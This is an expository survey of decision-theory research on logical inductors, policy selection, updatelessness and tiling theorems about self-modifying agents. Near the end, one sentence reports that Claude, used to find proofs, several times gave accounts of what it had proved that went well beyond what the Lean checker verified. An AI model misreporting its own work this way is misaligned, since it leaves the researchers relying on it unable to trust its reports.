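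The remaining problem is that the agent can predict its own exploration, which spoils its estimates. Demski addresses this by using an earlier stage of the inductor. Exploration can be unpredictable to the inductor after a short run but easy to predict for anyone who runs it longer. If the agent takes its estimates from the early stage, they are well behaved, and other players can still predict what it will try. This alone would only make the agent less intelligent, so Demski has the early stage choose a policy, which then chooses the action and can use the later stage's prices to do so.

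### How policy selection works

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* turns this idea into a definite procedure. Let f be a function that grows much more slowly than n, such as the logarithm, and let m = f(n). To decide on problem n, the agent first runs the inductor for m steps. It uses the resulting prices to score every policy p in a finite set $\mathcal P_n$, where each policy is a program that takes the later prices $P_n$ as input and outputs an action. The highest-scoring policy is

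$$\text{best}_n = \arg\max_{p \in \mathcal P_n} E_m\big(U(x) \,\big|\, f(x) = m \,\wedge\, \text{policy}(x) = p\big).$$

It then adopts a policy and runs it on the late prices:

$$\text{policy}_n = \begin{cases} \text{a random member of } \mathcal P_n & \text{if exploring},\\ \text{best}_n & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad A(n) = \text{policy}_n(P_n).$$

The score refers to an unknown problem x instead of n because n may be too large for the early market to handle. For example, if the early stage m is the base-2 logarithm of n and n = $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576, then m = 20. In binary, n has 21 digits and m has five, and the gap widens as n grows. A market at stage m might not yet trade sentences that mention n, but it can trade sentences about "whichever problem has stage m as its early stage". Demski assumes that traders have exponential time, not just polynomial time, so that the market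 has good beliefs about such sentences. If we round the logarithm down, stage 20 is the early stage for more than a million problems. This does little harm, because the policy can look up prices of sentences about the true n.

Exploration again uses self-referential sentences, but here they refer to the prices at stage m. The early stage therefore cannot predict when the agent will explore or which policy it will try, though anyone who computes well beyond stage m can predict both.

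The set of policies has to grow, since otherwise it might never include the best one, but it has to grow slowly. Suppose the market correctly values a familiar policy at 7, and a thousand new policies arrive that are all worth 5, with estimates that may be wrong by as much as 3 in either direction. The market will probably value some of the new ones at nearly 8. The agent picks one of those and gets 5 instead of 7. If another thousand arrive before the market has corrected its estimates, the same thing happens again. The estimate for whichever policy the agent picks may therefore stay too high forever, even if each policy's estimate eventually becomes accurate.

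Traders can prevent this if they have enough time. Suppose the chosen policy is always overestimated by some amount δ. A trader can list the policies whose estimates are within some distance smaller than δ of the highest estimate, and bet that all of them are too high. Traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, so the trader cannot always tell exactly which policy will be chosen, but the agent will run one on the list. The bets on that policy pay out, and the trader profits until the overestimate is gone. The trader must examine the whole set of policies within the computing time available at the early stage, which limits how large the set can be. Demski did not work out how fast the set can grow and only thought it "quite likely" that some rate works.

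A policy can be any program, including one that ignores the late prices and runs some other system of belief. Demski grants that choosing a policy might therefore seem no different from building a successor and handing everything over to it, but the policies that matter in the known test problems are short programs that rely on $P_n$ for most of the reasoning. The rule that defines LIDT only compares a few expected values, and NicerBot only looks up one probability. Limiting the policies' running time would make the choice easier to understand, though the results do not depend on such a limit.

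In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano asked how policy selection differs from UDT2. UDT2 is an informal successor to UDT 1.1 in which the agent chooses a program instead of a table of responses and also decides how long to think before choosing. Demski answered that policy selection, unlike UDT2, is precisely defined, and that it is only mostly updateless, to a degree set by f. Demski knew of no problem that policy selection should solve but UDT2 should not.

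Policy selection needs no separate theory of counterfactuals. Someone outside a decision problem can imagine putting different agents into it and compare the results. An agent inside the problem can't do this so easily, because it is one particular agent and will act in only one way. But the early stage of its inductor is still uncertain what the agent will do, so conditioning on different policies gives sensible answers. On this view, no stage gives the single correct account of what would have happened. Each gives its own, and some happen to have most of the properties people want from a counterfactual.

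### Results on the test problems

Demski argues informally for most of the results, by working out which policy has the highest value once the early stage's estimates are accurate. The results describe the agent's long-run behavior, which takes longer to reach because the early stage is always far behind. In the 5-and-10 problem, the easiest case, the agent tries each policy now and then, learns what each one earns, and settles on taking the 10.

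In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent pays if the digit is too hard for the inductor to compute by stage f(n). At that stage odd and even look equally likely, so a policy of paying scores higher than one of refusing. By stage n the agent may know that the digit is even, but it has already adopted the policy. In the bet, the best policy looks up the digit in $P_n$ before answering, so the agent uses its later knowledge. Comparing policies at stage f(n) should also work in Garrabrant's game with a random bit, because the inductor has not received the bit by then.

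The agent pays only if the digit is too hard for the early stage to compute. The 10,000th digit of pi is fixed and f keeps growing, so the early stage will eventually be able to compute it, and from then on the agent refuses. For the agent to keep paying forever, the digits must get harder as n increases, faster than the early stage improves. Demski treats the choice of f as a real trade-off. A slower f makes the agent pay on easier digits too, but it also means the policy is chosen by a stage that gives significant weight to more absurd possibilities.

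Stuart Armstrong suggested in the comments that the agent could look for muggings at the beginning and decide on its response as soon as it detects one. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor for the agent to recognise a mugging or work out how to respond. Armstrong also proposed committing to ignore the coin. Demski thought this acceptable as special-case reasoning, but doubted that all information can be divided neatly into what to ignore and what to act on. Choosing a policy covers both cases and those in between.

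In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent does well if f(n) is small enough compared with g(n), the number of steps for which the predictor runs the inductor. The predictor can then calculate which policy the agent has chosen, even when the agent is exploring. With the earlier payoffs, and a predictor that fills the box in proportion to its confidence, an agent that takes one box with probability p gets 10p − p = 9p. The best policy is to always take one box, which earns 9 units. The agent learns this by exploring, because the box is full on days when it tries that policy. If the predictor instead fills the box with all 10 units once its confidence reaches 95%, the agent can do slightly better by taking one box just over 95% of the time, which earns about 9.05.

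If f(n) were larger than g(n), the early stage would already know the prediction and take both boxes, just as LIDT does.

Agents that search for proofs cannot easily copy this solution. In the comments on *Predictable Exploration*, Demski considers an agent that reasons in Peano arithmetic against a predictor with stronger axioms. If the agent always stopped thinking early, it could take one box and get the million, because it could see that the predictor would find a proof that it takes one box. But it is hard for the agent to stop early here and still think for longer where that helps. It would need to reach a moment when it is still simple enough for the predictor to follow but can already verify that the predictor makes no false predictions in the time it has. Demski thinks it very unlikely that such a moment exists, for reasons connected with Löb's theorem. An inductor doesn't need this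 verification, since it learns to trust stronger axioms.

Demski adds a variant in which the agent's existence is at stake. A creator who wants flowers planted examines an agent's code and runs the agent only if it will predictably plant them. Planting is a nuisance to the agent, but it would rather plant flowers than never exist. If the early stage is uncertain whether the agent exists, the problem has the same structure as Agent Simulates Predictor, with existence in place of the money, and the agent plants flowers. But a designer might reasonably start the inductor with axioms about the agent or data from the agent's senses. The early stage could then infer that the agent exists and have no reason to choose a policy of planting flowers.

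Policy selection does better than LICDT on XOR blackmail. LICDT pays a researcher who can predict it perfectly, because it considers only the days when the letter arrives. Policy selection uses an early stage of the inductor to compare paying and refusing over all days. The disaster is equally common under either policy and refusing costs less, so the agent chooses to refuse and still refuses when the letter arrives.

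For the prisoner's dilemma, Demski only guesses that two such agents might end up playing something like NicerBot. They could not settle on exactly NicerBot, because each player has a reason to be slightly less generous than the other. Against a NicerBot with δ at 0.01, cooperating 99% of the time earns 2.01, while always cooperating earns 2. Demski thinks it plausible that they would hover around NicerBot without converging, but this argument is far weaker than the one about blackmail, where one policy is better whatever anyone else does.

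Policies can also depend on any other sentence in the market, including sentences unrelated to the game. Two drivers at a junction do something similar when each goes or stops according to a traffic light they both see. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, and Demski expects play between these agents to resemble one more than it resembles a Nash equilibrium, in which players choose independently. Two agents with different functions f might behave very differently. If one fixes its policy at stage 20 and the other at stage 1,000, the later one can probably calculate the earlier one's policy and has to adapt to it.

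Policy selection fails Troll Bridge, since the early stage of any growing f eventually finds the Löbian proof that crossing is bad.

### The choice of f

Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick", mainly because of f. The early stage should come after the inductor's beliefs have become sensible but before it learns anything the agent would do better not to act on. The method doesn't identify that point or guarantee that it exists.

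Suppose the inductor's beliefs become sensible at stage 100. If f is the square root, the agent starts choosing sensible policies at n = 10,000. If f is the logarithm to base 2, it doesn't start until n = $2^{100}$, which is more than $10^{30}$. But at n = 1,000,000, the square root gives an early stage of 1,000, so the agent will refuse to pay Omega on any digit that the inductor can compute in 1,000 steps. The logarithm gives an early stage of about 20, when the inductor has learned almost nothing. In practice, a designer would not know at which stage the inductor's beliefs become sensible.

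### Reflective stability and a locked-in policy

The agent cares about only one problem at a time, so the question of whether it would want to replace its decision procedure between problems doesn't arise. Demski raises the question by extending the set-up to a series of decisions within a single problem. The early stage picks one policy for the whole series, and at each step the policy receives new observations, which can include the prices from a longer run of the inductor.

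Demski expects, but did not prove, that some consistency result holds here. If the policy would prefer to be replaced by another program that runs about as fast, it can look up what the inductor predicts that program would do and do that itself, so it gains nothing from the replacement. The argument requires a limit on the policies' running time, and it doesn't cover cases where the agent rewrites its code only to make it faster or because Omega offers a reward for doing so.

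Even with a proof, the agent would be locked into its policy, and it would find any better one only if the program it chose early on happened to search for it. Demski would prefer an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use while remaining stable, but did not expect this approach to produce one.

*Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* helps explain why this is hard. Garrabrant argues there that a single centre of control has to govern an agent at all times if its earlier and later selves are never to disagree. The centre must be simple enough for the weak early self to follow, and the powerful later self must still obey it. Within one problem, the early stage of the inductor that chooses the policy has roughly this role. But f(n) grows across problems, so later stages take over the role, and stage 1,000 may reject a policy that stage 20 would have endorsed.

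### Adding a still earlier stage

In his original post, Demski asked whether there was a principled way to avoid the chaos of an early market without learning too much. Years later, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested in the comments that the agent could run the inductor to stage f(f(n)) and let that stage decide how stage f(n) should choose the policy for turning $P_n$ into an action. If f is the logarithm and n is about a million, the extra stage would be stage 4. *Predictable Exploration* had already suggested that there could be several such layers, partly to deal with opponents who try to teach the agent generous policies. It had also noted that some stage still has to come first, and that someone has to decide how early a stage can be trusted with that power.

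Demski replied that it would be better in principle to respect human intuitions about what an agent should be updateless about. An agent that ignores too much could give up control to beings we don't think exist, because its early beliefs give them some probability. One that takes too much into account could miss the chance to cooperate with distant agents who reason as it does.

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on the question and tried some schemes with more layers, agreed that extra layers help in particular cases. They better protect the agent from learning something harmful before it has decided how to respond. But they also leave the first decision to a stage that is more likely to make a silly one, and the designer still has to decide how fast f should grow.

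Soto went further and argued that no general solution can exist. An early market is chaotic because it has updated on too little information, while a late one has updated on more than it should. To find the right point between them, an agent would have to know which information to use before looking at it. It could know this only by having already thought the matter through, in which case it has updated on everything, or by being lucky in its starting beliefs. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto made the same point about commitments in general: agents with different starting beliefs will make different choices about what to update on, and each has to choose before it has done much thinking.

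This argument rules out a choice of f that works in every environment, but not one that works well on the problems an agent is likely to meet. Soto agrees with Demski that finding such a choice means studying those problems and the beliefs people start from. Demski's post had been slightly more hopeful about theory. He would have been surprised by a principled rule for choosing f, but also surprised if nothing formal could be said about where a good choice lies.

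## Giving a logical inductor a prior it can act from

Policy selection needs a stage of the inductor that is sensible but not yet too well informed. An ordinary updateless agent doesn't have to find one, because it can always go back to its prior. Several researchers have tried to give an inductor such a prior.

### Universal inductors

Soon after the logical induction paper appeared, Garrabrant described the universal inductor, a version of the algorithm that never receives any theorems. On day n it has a probability distribution $P_n$ over infinite strings of 0s and 1s. The basic sentences have the form "the kth bit is a 1", and $P_n$ gives a price to every sentence built from them with "and", "or" and "not". The prices must meet the logical induction criterion for a deductive process that supplies nothing. Since no bet is ever settled, traders can profit only by anticipating how prices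 will move.

Suppose each sentence of arithmetic has its own position in the string. To incorporate theorems, we condition $P_n$ on a 1 at the position of every sentence proved in Peano arithmetic by day n. The result is a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic. Conditioning on the theorems of ZFC instead gives a logical inductor for ZFC.

This looks like what an updateless agent needs. An ordinary inductor's judgement improves as it takes in theorems, and the two can't be separated afterwards. A universal inductor can run long enough to develop good judgement while the theorems stay in a separate list. The agent could then choose a policy from $P_n$ without conditioning on that list.

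Garrabrant tried to build such an agent. Each day it outputs one bit, which is its action. One part of the agent supplies a list of logical facts. The other part chooses a policy, which assigns an action to every list that might turn up. A possible world W is an infinite string, and $U_n(W)$ is its utility. The agent is itself a program, so each world also settles which policy it chooses. Writing $\mathcal W_p$ for the worlds in which it chooses p, the agent picks

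$$\arg\max_{p}\; E_{W \sim P_n}\big[\,U_n(W)\,\big|\,W \in \mathcal W_p\,\big]$$

and then does whatever this policy assigns to the actual list.

The construction fails in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi. The agent pays only if $P_n$ leaves the digit uncertain, and a powerful universal inductor does not. In the limit, the inductor's probabilities are at least a fixed fraction of those in a standard prior that favours strings that short programs can print, and a short program can print pi.

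If the program takes 1,000 bits to write down, the prior gives pi a probability of roughly $2^{-1000}$. If the digits were coin flips, any particular run of 2,000 binary digits would have a probability of $2^{-2000}$. So once the inductor has seen 2,000 binary digits of pi, the hypothesis that the string is pi is ahead of the coin-flip hypothesis by a factor of about $2^{1000}$. A string that first departs from pi near the millionth digit is about a million times less probable than pi itself, because describing where it departs takes about 20 more bits.

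The agent therefore knows whether Omega's digit is even without receiving any theorems, and it refuses to pay when the digit is even. Garrabrant attributed this to a universal inductor being uncertain about which theory the string obeys, when the mugging requires uncertainty about what a computation outputs. The agent is updateless about the theory, but that doesn't help because it can extrapolate the digits without knowing the theory.

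Garrabrant concluded that being updateless about the theory was mostly a distraction. A commenter defended the earlier research on complete theories as an analogy, because asking what an imaginary device that settles every mathematical question would output is a little like asking what a very long computation will output. But the commenter agreed that it was time to move on.

### Doubts about impossible digits

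By 2018 some of the researchers had begun to wonder whether an agent should be fully updateless about mathematics at all. A forum post written after a discussion with Demski argued that the universal inductor's behavior in the mugging might be the best possible. In its version, Omega uses a distant binary digit of pi. If the digit is 1, Omega pays $2 to an agent that would have paid $1 on a 0. If the inductor gives the digit a probability p of being 1, a policy of paying is worth

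$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1.$$

An inductor that knows the digit has p near 1 or near 0. If p is near 1, it adopts the policy of paying and collects $2 without ever having to hand over anything. If p is near 0, it refuses and loses nothing. If half the digits are 1s, it averages $1 a round, whereas an agent that always pays averages 50 cents.

When the digit is 1, Omega asks what the agent would do if the digit were 0. An agent that had calculated a 0 would refuse, so this approach earns the $2 only if the agent still calculates a 1 in the situation Omega imagines. The post argues that it often would, because an inductor's traders calculate the digits in so many ways. Some use well-known algorithms, and others use ones that nobody has discovered yet. Some work on encrypted data, and some check whether anyone has tampered with them. To deceive them all, Omega would have to falsify one related fact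 after another until it had altered all of mathematics.

Omega might instead alter only the calculations it can easily find. Suppose the digit is really 1, and imagine two inductors that differ only in how they worked it out. In the first, most of the wealth belongs to traders whose calculations Omega overlooks. When Omega imagines a 0, this inductor still believes the digit is 1, so it would pay, and Omega rewards it. The second inductor's wealth is mostly held by traders whose calculations Omega alters, so it believes the digit is 0, refuses to pay, and gets nothing. The post concludes that the mugging is an unfair problem because it rewards agents for how they think rather than what they do.

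Two commenters disagreed. One pointed out that the problem is interesting only when the digit is too hard for the agent to calculate in advance. An inductor with limited time doesn't know such a digit, regardless of what it would believe in the limit.

The other described a mugging in which Omega doesn't have to falsify anything. At first nobody, including Omega, can compute a certain digit of pi, but later everybody can. Before the digit can be computed, Omega estimates the probability q that the agent will pay $1 if the digit is odd. Later, if the digit is even, Omega pays the agent $10 with probability q. If it is odd, the agent chooses whether to pay $1. An agent that can be relied on to pay expects ½ × $10 − ½ × $1 = $4.50, and one that will refuse expects nothing. Omega is predicting what the agent will do in a future it can't yet rule out, which answers the charge of unfairness, at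 least for predictors that are as ignorant as the agent when they predict.

This objection doesn't affect the post's other argument. Suppose the agent may look at a clue before it chooses a policy. The clue is 0 or 1 with equal probability and matches the final bit 75% of the time. Omega again pays $2 if the final bit is 1 to agents that would pay $1 if it were 0. Always paying is worth 50 cents on average. If the clue is 1, paying is worth 0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1 = $1.25. If the clue is 0, paying is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25. So an agent that looks, and pays only when the clue is 1, averages 62.5 cents.

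This assumes that Omega keeps the clue fixed when it imagines the other final bit. If Omega always imagines a clue of 0 along with a final bit of 0, an agent that refuses after seeing a 0 never gets the $2, so it should choose its policy before looking. The post proves more generally that an agent never loses on average by learning information that the predictor holds fixed. The agent should therefore learn all of it, then choose a policy for the rest. The proof uses ordinary probability, so it doesn't strictly apply to an inductor.

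### When to obey early beliefs

Garrabrant's universal inductor contained too much information to be a useful prior, but in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) worry about priors that contain too little. A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so an agent that does what its earliest self would have committed to is acting on nearly arbitrary judgements. Demski et al. want an agent whose bad early beliefs do little harm once it has better information.

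They illustrate this with a mugging that uses a biased coin, whose probability of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Omega first shows the agent demonstration flips and then makes the flip that counts. As before, it asks for $10 on heads, and on tails it pays $100 if the agent would have paid on heads.

In one version, Omega considers only what the agent would do after the demonstration flips it actually saw. If h is the probability of heads given those flips, paying is worth

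$$100(1-h) - 10h = 100 - 110h$$

dollars, so the agent should pay if h is below 10/11, or about 91%, and refuse if it is above. With k heads in n demonstration flips, h is (k + 1)/(n + 2). After nine heads in ten flips, h is 10/12, and paying is worth about $8.33. After ten heads in ten flips, h is 11/12, and paying would lose about 83 cents on average, so the agent refuses.

In the other version, Omega considers everything the agent might have seen. On tails, Omega pays the $100 with a probability equal to the agent's total probability of paying, summed over all the possible demonstrations. If a sequence of demonstration flips has probability r, being willing to pay after it raises the agent's chance of getting the $100 on tails by r. Tails has a prior probability of ½, so this willingness is worth ½ × 100r = 50r dollars, and it costs at most 10r dollars. The agent should therefore pay after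 every sequence, even after ten heads in a row.

Both answers come from UDT 1.1. In the version where Omega takes the evidence into account, the agent acts exactly as though it had updated on it. Demski and colleagues explain this by splitting expected utility into branches. Let φ say that the agent responds in a certain way in one branch, and let o range over the things it might observe. Then

$$E(U \mid \varphi) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid \varphi)\, E(U \mid \varphi, o).$$

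If φ has almost no effect on the other branches' utility or on any branch's probability, the agent can choose its response by considering only the branch it is in. The branches are independent in this way in the bet on a digit of pi, but not in the mugging.

An inductor with a prior of this kind could start with poor beliefs about a digit and still use its later calculations wherever the branches are independent. But it would also have to use its early prices to judge whether they are independent. It also needs something to play the role of o, because thinking alone can change its prices without it observing anything.

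### Why a belief state is too large to price

Demski and colleagues propose treating the agent's whole list of prices as its observation. A policy then specifies an action for every list the agent might have, and an updateless agent must assign a probability to each list.

A logical inductor can't use its ordinary prices to assign probabilities to whole lists of its future prices, because it prices only finitely many sentences on any day. Suppose that today it prices a thousand. A sentence that states tomorrow's price for each of them must contain all thousand, so it is longer than any sentence the inductor prices today. The inductor will eventually price sentences of that length, but by then its price lists will be longer still.

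Policy selection avoids assigning a probability to each price list, but it commits the agent to one program. A prior over these lists would let the agent evaluate its response to each one separately.

### Bayesian Logical Induction

*Understanding Trust* describes a way to assign these probabilities, from unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat. The method takes a logical inductor Q whose prices obey the rules for "and", "or" and "not" on every day, and turns it into another inductor P.

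Eisenstat calls a sentence small on a given day if the market sets a real price for it, and large otherwise. The number of small sentences grows faster than any polynomial, so an efficient trader can't trade on the large ones in time to exploit their prices. The designer can therefore choose those prices freely without violating the logical induction criterion. Eisenstat uses this freedom to make the inductor's updates look like conditioning.

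P rounds each day's prices to one of finitely many lists. The rounding must become finer quickly, or traders could exploit it. Let q be one such list, written out in full, and let q[φ] be its price for φ. Four constraints define P.

The first keeps the ordinary prices. For every small sentence φ, $P_n(\varphi)$ is $Q_n(\varphi)$ after rounding.

Under the second, P defers to later price lists. If m is later than n, then

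$$P_n(\varphi \mid Q_m = q) = q[\varphi].$$

Suppose φ costs 50 cents today and will be listed at either 80 or 20 cents tomorrow. Today's probability for φ, conditional on tomorrow's listed price being 80 cents, must be 0.8.

The third settles conflicts between lists in favour of the latest one. If tomorrow's list prices φ at 80 cents and next week's prices it at 95, the probability of φ given both lists is 0.95.

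The fourth ties the probabilities of tomorrow's lists to today's prices:

$$P_{n-1}(\varphi) = \sum_{q} P_{n-1}(Q_n = q)\; q[\varphi].$$

In the example, equal chances of a later price of 80 or 20 cents give an expected price of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which is today's price. Chances of 70% and 30% would give 0.62, so the constraint rules them out. An ordinary inductor's prices agree with its expected later prices only in the long run, but here they agree every day.

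When tomorrow comes and the list really does put φ at 80 cents, the new price is the old probability conditional on that list. In general, if q is the rounded list that appears on day n + 1,

$$P_{n+1}(\varphi) = P_n(\varphi \mid Q_{n+1} = q).$$

An ordinary inductor violates this equation because its prices can change without any new theorem to condition on. Eisenstat's inductor treats the new price list itself as what it has learned. The deductive process must also supply a sentence recording each day's list, so that the market agrees with this once it starts pricing sentences that long.

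In counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi, the agent now has two branches to compare. Today a share in "the digit is even" costs 50 cents. Tomorrow, after the calculation, it will cost either $1 or nothing, with equal probability. The agent can ask today what it should do if tomorrow's price list has the share at $1, while the list with the share at $0 still has a probability of one half.

Unfortunately, the constraints also allow P to be certain that tomorrow's price list will be the same as today's, which is useless. If P gives probability 1 to a list that puts φ at 50 cents, the sum is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and all four constraints hold. In the toy case, suppose P gives probability w to a list at 80 cents, w to one at 20 cents, and the rest to one at 50 cents. The sum is 0.5 for every w from 0 to ½, so the constraints don't require w to be above zero.

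With w at zero, the inductor assigned zero probability to every change in its prices. An updateless agent with such a prior gives no weight to the branches in which it learns that the digit is even or odd, so it has no reason to prefer paying Omega to refusing. The inductor's beliefs about small sentences probably contradict this certainty as well, because a logical inductor learns that its prices keep changing and will give that claim a high probability when it is short enough to have a price. Demski and colleagues therefore regard Eisenstat's constraints as incomplete, since they don't make the large beliefs agree with the small ones.

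They also suggest a version without rounding, in which the sum becomes an integral over all price lists and each term uses the probability that tomorrow's list falls within a small distance ε of q. The printed formula can't be right, because the volume of lists within ε of q shrinks as ε does, and the integral goes to zero whatever the price of φ. Dividing by that volume would fix this, but the inductor could still be certain that prices will stay the same.

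### Further conditions on large beliefs

An agent with sensible probabilities for price lists must still estimate what follows from a given response to a given list. The sentence "I pay when my price list is q" is large because it contains q. The inductor may have learned a lot about what happens when the agent pays, but nothing yet requires it to apply that knowledge to a sentence this large.

Martín Soto proposed a condition called universal instantiation, which requires the inductor to assign a statement about any particular x at least as much probability as it assigns the same statement about all x, however long the name of that particular x is. For example, if it assigns 90% probability to the statement that it loses $10 whenever its prices show the digit to be even and it pays, it must assign at least 90% to the same statement about the particular list q.

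Demski and colleagues would also require the expected value of a sum to equal the sum of the expected values. An agent's expected net gain from Omega would then equal its expected winnings minus its expected payments, even when the agent conditions on a large sentence. They conjecture that some combination of these conditions with Eisenstat's would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent that is still learning mathematics.

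The conditions go back to joint work that Soto and Demski presented in 2023. Soto lists it as a working paper with Alex Appel, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*. The work produced a version of updateless decision theory for inductors, but Demski and colleagues say this version was not very good and the work led to no theorem about self-trust.

### What the self-trust theorems prove

An updateless agent already does what it would have wanted to commit to, so it should have no reason to rewrite itself. This argument is informal, and *In Defense of Open Minded UDT* says its author knew of no theorem confirming it. *Understanding Trust* gives several such theorems, which Demski and colleagues present as mathematical sketches. They call these results tiling theorems because a property that each version of an agent wants to preserve in the next repeats over time, like tiles across a floor.

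In this framework, a policy assigns an action to each observation. Some actions are self-modifying, meaning they also fix the agent's response to other observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same from outside but doesn't modify the agent. For instance, a robot might rewire its own circuits with a soldering iron or only pretend to.

The theorem about UDT 1.1 needs one substantial assumption, that utility depends only on how the agent ends up behaving. Given any policy that includes self-modification, we can replace each self-modifying action with its harmless twin and write the changed responses directly into the policy. The new policy leads to the same behavior, so it has the same expected utility. UDT 1.1 therefore never strictly prefers a policy that includes self-modification.

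Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying. UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one calculation, so there is no later decision for the agent to trust. A capable agent can't plan like that, and a useful theorem should apply to an agent that doesn't know exactly what its later self will do.

UDT 1.0 comes closer, since it is uncertain about its other responses, but it has trouble coordinating with itself, which can give it a reason to self-modify. In Demski and colleagues' example, an agent presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and chooses again. It knows which attempt it is on. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it is 80% sure that it presses red on the other attempt, red is worth $4 and green is worth $2, so it presses red. If it could also press green now and rewire itself to press green next time, that option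 would be worth $10, so it would want to modify itself.

Some assumption has to exclude such cases. The simplest is that if a policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good when the agent considers that action alone. The theorem then follows in a few lines, but the agent trusts itself only because the assumption guarantees that the agent has nothing to regret.

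The main theorem has the agent reason about its own decision procedure. It assumes that:

- a self-modifying action fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and can't force another self-modification;
- such an action is worth the same as its harmless twin would be if the agent were going to respond in the new way anyway;
- the agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, although it may not know which actions this leads to;
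- the agent is certain that the best response to one observation, considered alone, is also the response it would pick if it planned that response together with its best ordinary response to another observation;
- the agent expects at least as much from a later self that will make the jointly best choice as it would if it knew what that choice was.

Suppose the robot is deciding on Monday whether to rewire itself to give a certain response on Tuesday. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire and giving that response anyway, so it can't be worth more than the best available pair of responses for the two days. UDT 1.0 would choose Tuesday's response from that pair by itself, and the robot knows that it will be following UDT 1.0. So if the robot chooses Monday's response from the same pair, it can expect to do at least as well without rewiring itself.

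The last assumption in the list is the most doubtful. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. Suppose the robot calculates that the best pair of responses is worth 10, but it isn't sure that its later self will find the right one, so it expects only 9 from leaving the choice open. It would then prefer to fix Tuesday's response now. An appendix gives an alternative version of the theorem that changes this assumption and the one about planning together, but it still requires the agent to expect the full value of the best choice.

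The Monday and Tuesday robots use the same prior throughout, and none of the theorems covers an agent that is uncertain about computations. An inductor's prices may change between Monday and Tuesday because of what it worked out overnight, and its Monday self might want to prevent its Tuesday self from acting on the difference. The proof also nests expected values, so the prior must be able to describe itself. A known method allows this without contradiction, but it isn't computationally feasible. Bayesian Logical Induction is meant to provide a prior that both days can share and a way for that prior to change through thought, but it is only conjectured that a theorem follows from this.

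### Work since the theorems

An unsigned set of notes, *Tiling Without Omniscience*, tries to take that step. It first shows that small errors in the doubtful assumption have small effects. If the agent undervalues the choice it leaves to its later self by at most 0.02, it prefers self-modification by at most 0.02. The notes then give the agent repeated decisions in which each pair of responses has a fixed value, and let it learn these values by testing promises, as Oesterheld and colleagues' agents do. Under further conditions on the inductor and the decision problem, the average advantage the agent sees in modifying itself shrinks to zero. This result needs fewer conditions on how the responses interact if the agent keeps trying every pair of responses on a shrinking fraction of rounds.

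This addresses errors in estimating values, but it leaves out the conflict between an early and a late stage of the inductor. The notes compare modifying with not modifying at a single day's prices, because an updateless agent commits to its policy once. The difficult case is when an action will look best at tomorrow's prices but not at today's. The notes also leave open what happens when the agent's successor runs its own inductor.

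Demski has meanwhile turned to a simpler kind of agent. Demski's mentor page at MATS, a research training programme, describes a project on when a logical inductor representing human scientific and philosophical progress should trust another representing progress in AI. According to the page, Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and studies trust between agents that update on what they learn. In *What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026), Demski reports working on this with Anson Berns, using the AI model Claude to find proofs and the proof checker Lean to verify them. Several times they found large gaps between Claude's account of what it had proved and what Lean had checked. Demski calls the set-up naive as decision theory because it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and ignores updatelessness.

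Demski is still pursuing a better tiling theorem. *Coherent Care*, a 2026 essay that lays groundwork for one, argues that updateless decision theory gives the best policy for any problem in which the agent's beliefs given each observation match the actual frequencies. But the description of a decision problem specifies only the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice. A causal or evidential agent can act on those beliefs, while an updateless agent has to supply its own prior. Demski considers this a drawback, because it is unclear what a real agent's prior is and which mathematical truths that prior should already contain.

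## How much logical knowledge an agent should ignore when it decides

Even an agent with a good prior must decide which of its later discoveries to use when making choices. Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that no general rule can determine this, because learning improves some decisions and makes others worse.

Ignoring the 10,000th digit of pi is worth $45 in both the mugging and the bet, while using it is worth nothing in the mugging and $50 in the bet. If a fraction m of the agent's encounters are muggings and the rest are bets, always ignoring the digit earns $45 on average and always using it earns 50(1 − m) dollars. Ignoring it is therefore better if more than 10% of the encounters are muggings.

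Soto accepts that an agent able to tell the games apart in advance would pay in the mugging and use the digit in the bet. If an agent knew that the digit would be useful only for answering a quiz-show host, it could plan to compute the digit on the show and then forget it. But agents usually can't foresee what a piece of mathematics will be useful for.

The agent also can't learn everything first and then decide which facts to use. Soto argues that this decision, like the choice of an early stage in policy selection, would depend on everything the agent had learned. An agent that has computed that the digit is 8 and considers disregarding it will notice that doing so costs $10. If the agent's procedure gives the same answer whatever the digit is, the agent is being updateless, and the digit hasn't helped it choose.

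Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never has to avoid information. It responds to each fact as its past self would have wanted, so a fact can hurt it only if someone punishes it for knowing. Another commenter added that an updateless agent can choose the policy of updating on everything, so it should do at least as well as an agent that always updates. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can let its actions depend on new facts when that looks better according to its prior, and admitted to having caricatured such agents as scared of learning. But the agent does "at least as well" only as measured by its prior, which may be badly wrong if the agent formed it before thinking much.

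### Commitments as sets of facts

Soto also built a simple model of the options, in which a commitment is a set of facts that the agent will not update on. An agent updates on a fact if its actions would have been different had the fact been different. With three facts p, q and r, there are eight commitments, from ignoring nothing to ignoring all three. Ignoring p and q is more updateless than ignoring p alone. But ignoring only p and ignoring only q can't be ranked, so agents don't lie on a single scale of updatelessness.

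A commenter asked whether complete updatelessness would mean always doing the same thing, and the definition implies that it would. Complete updatelessness is therefore stricter than updateless decision theory, whose policies let actions depend on observations. A set of facts also can't express the rule "ignore the digit in the mugging and use it in the bet".

There are infinitely many mathematical facts, and so uncountably many sets of facts an agent could ignore. But an agent commits to ignoring a set by running a program, and there are only countably many programs, so most of these sets have no program that specifies them. The agent can list a hundred facts to ignore, or a hundred to use. To split the facts into two infinite groups, it needs a rule, such as "ignore every digit of pi after the sixth".

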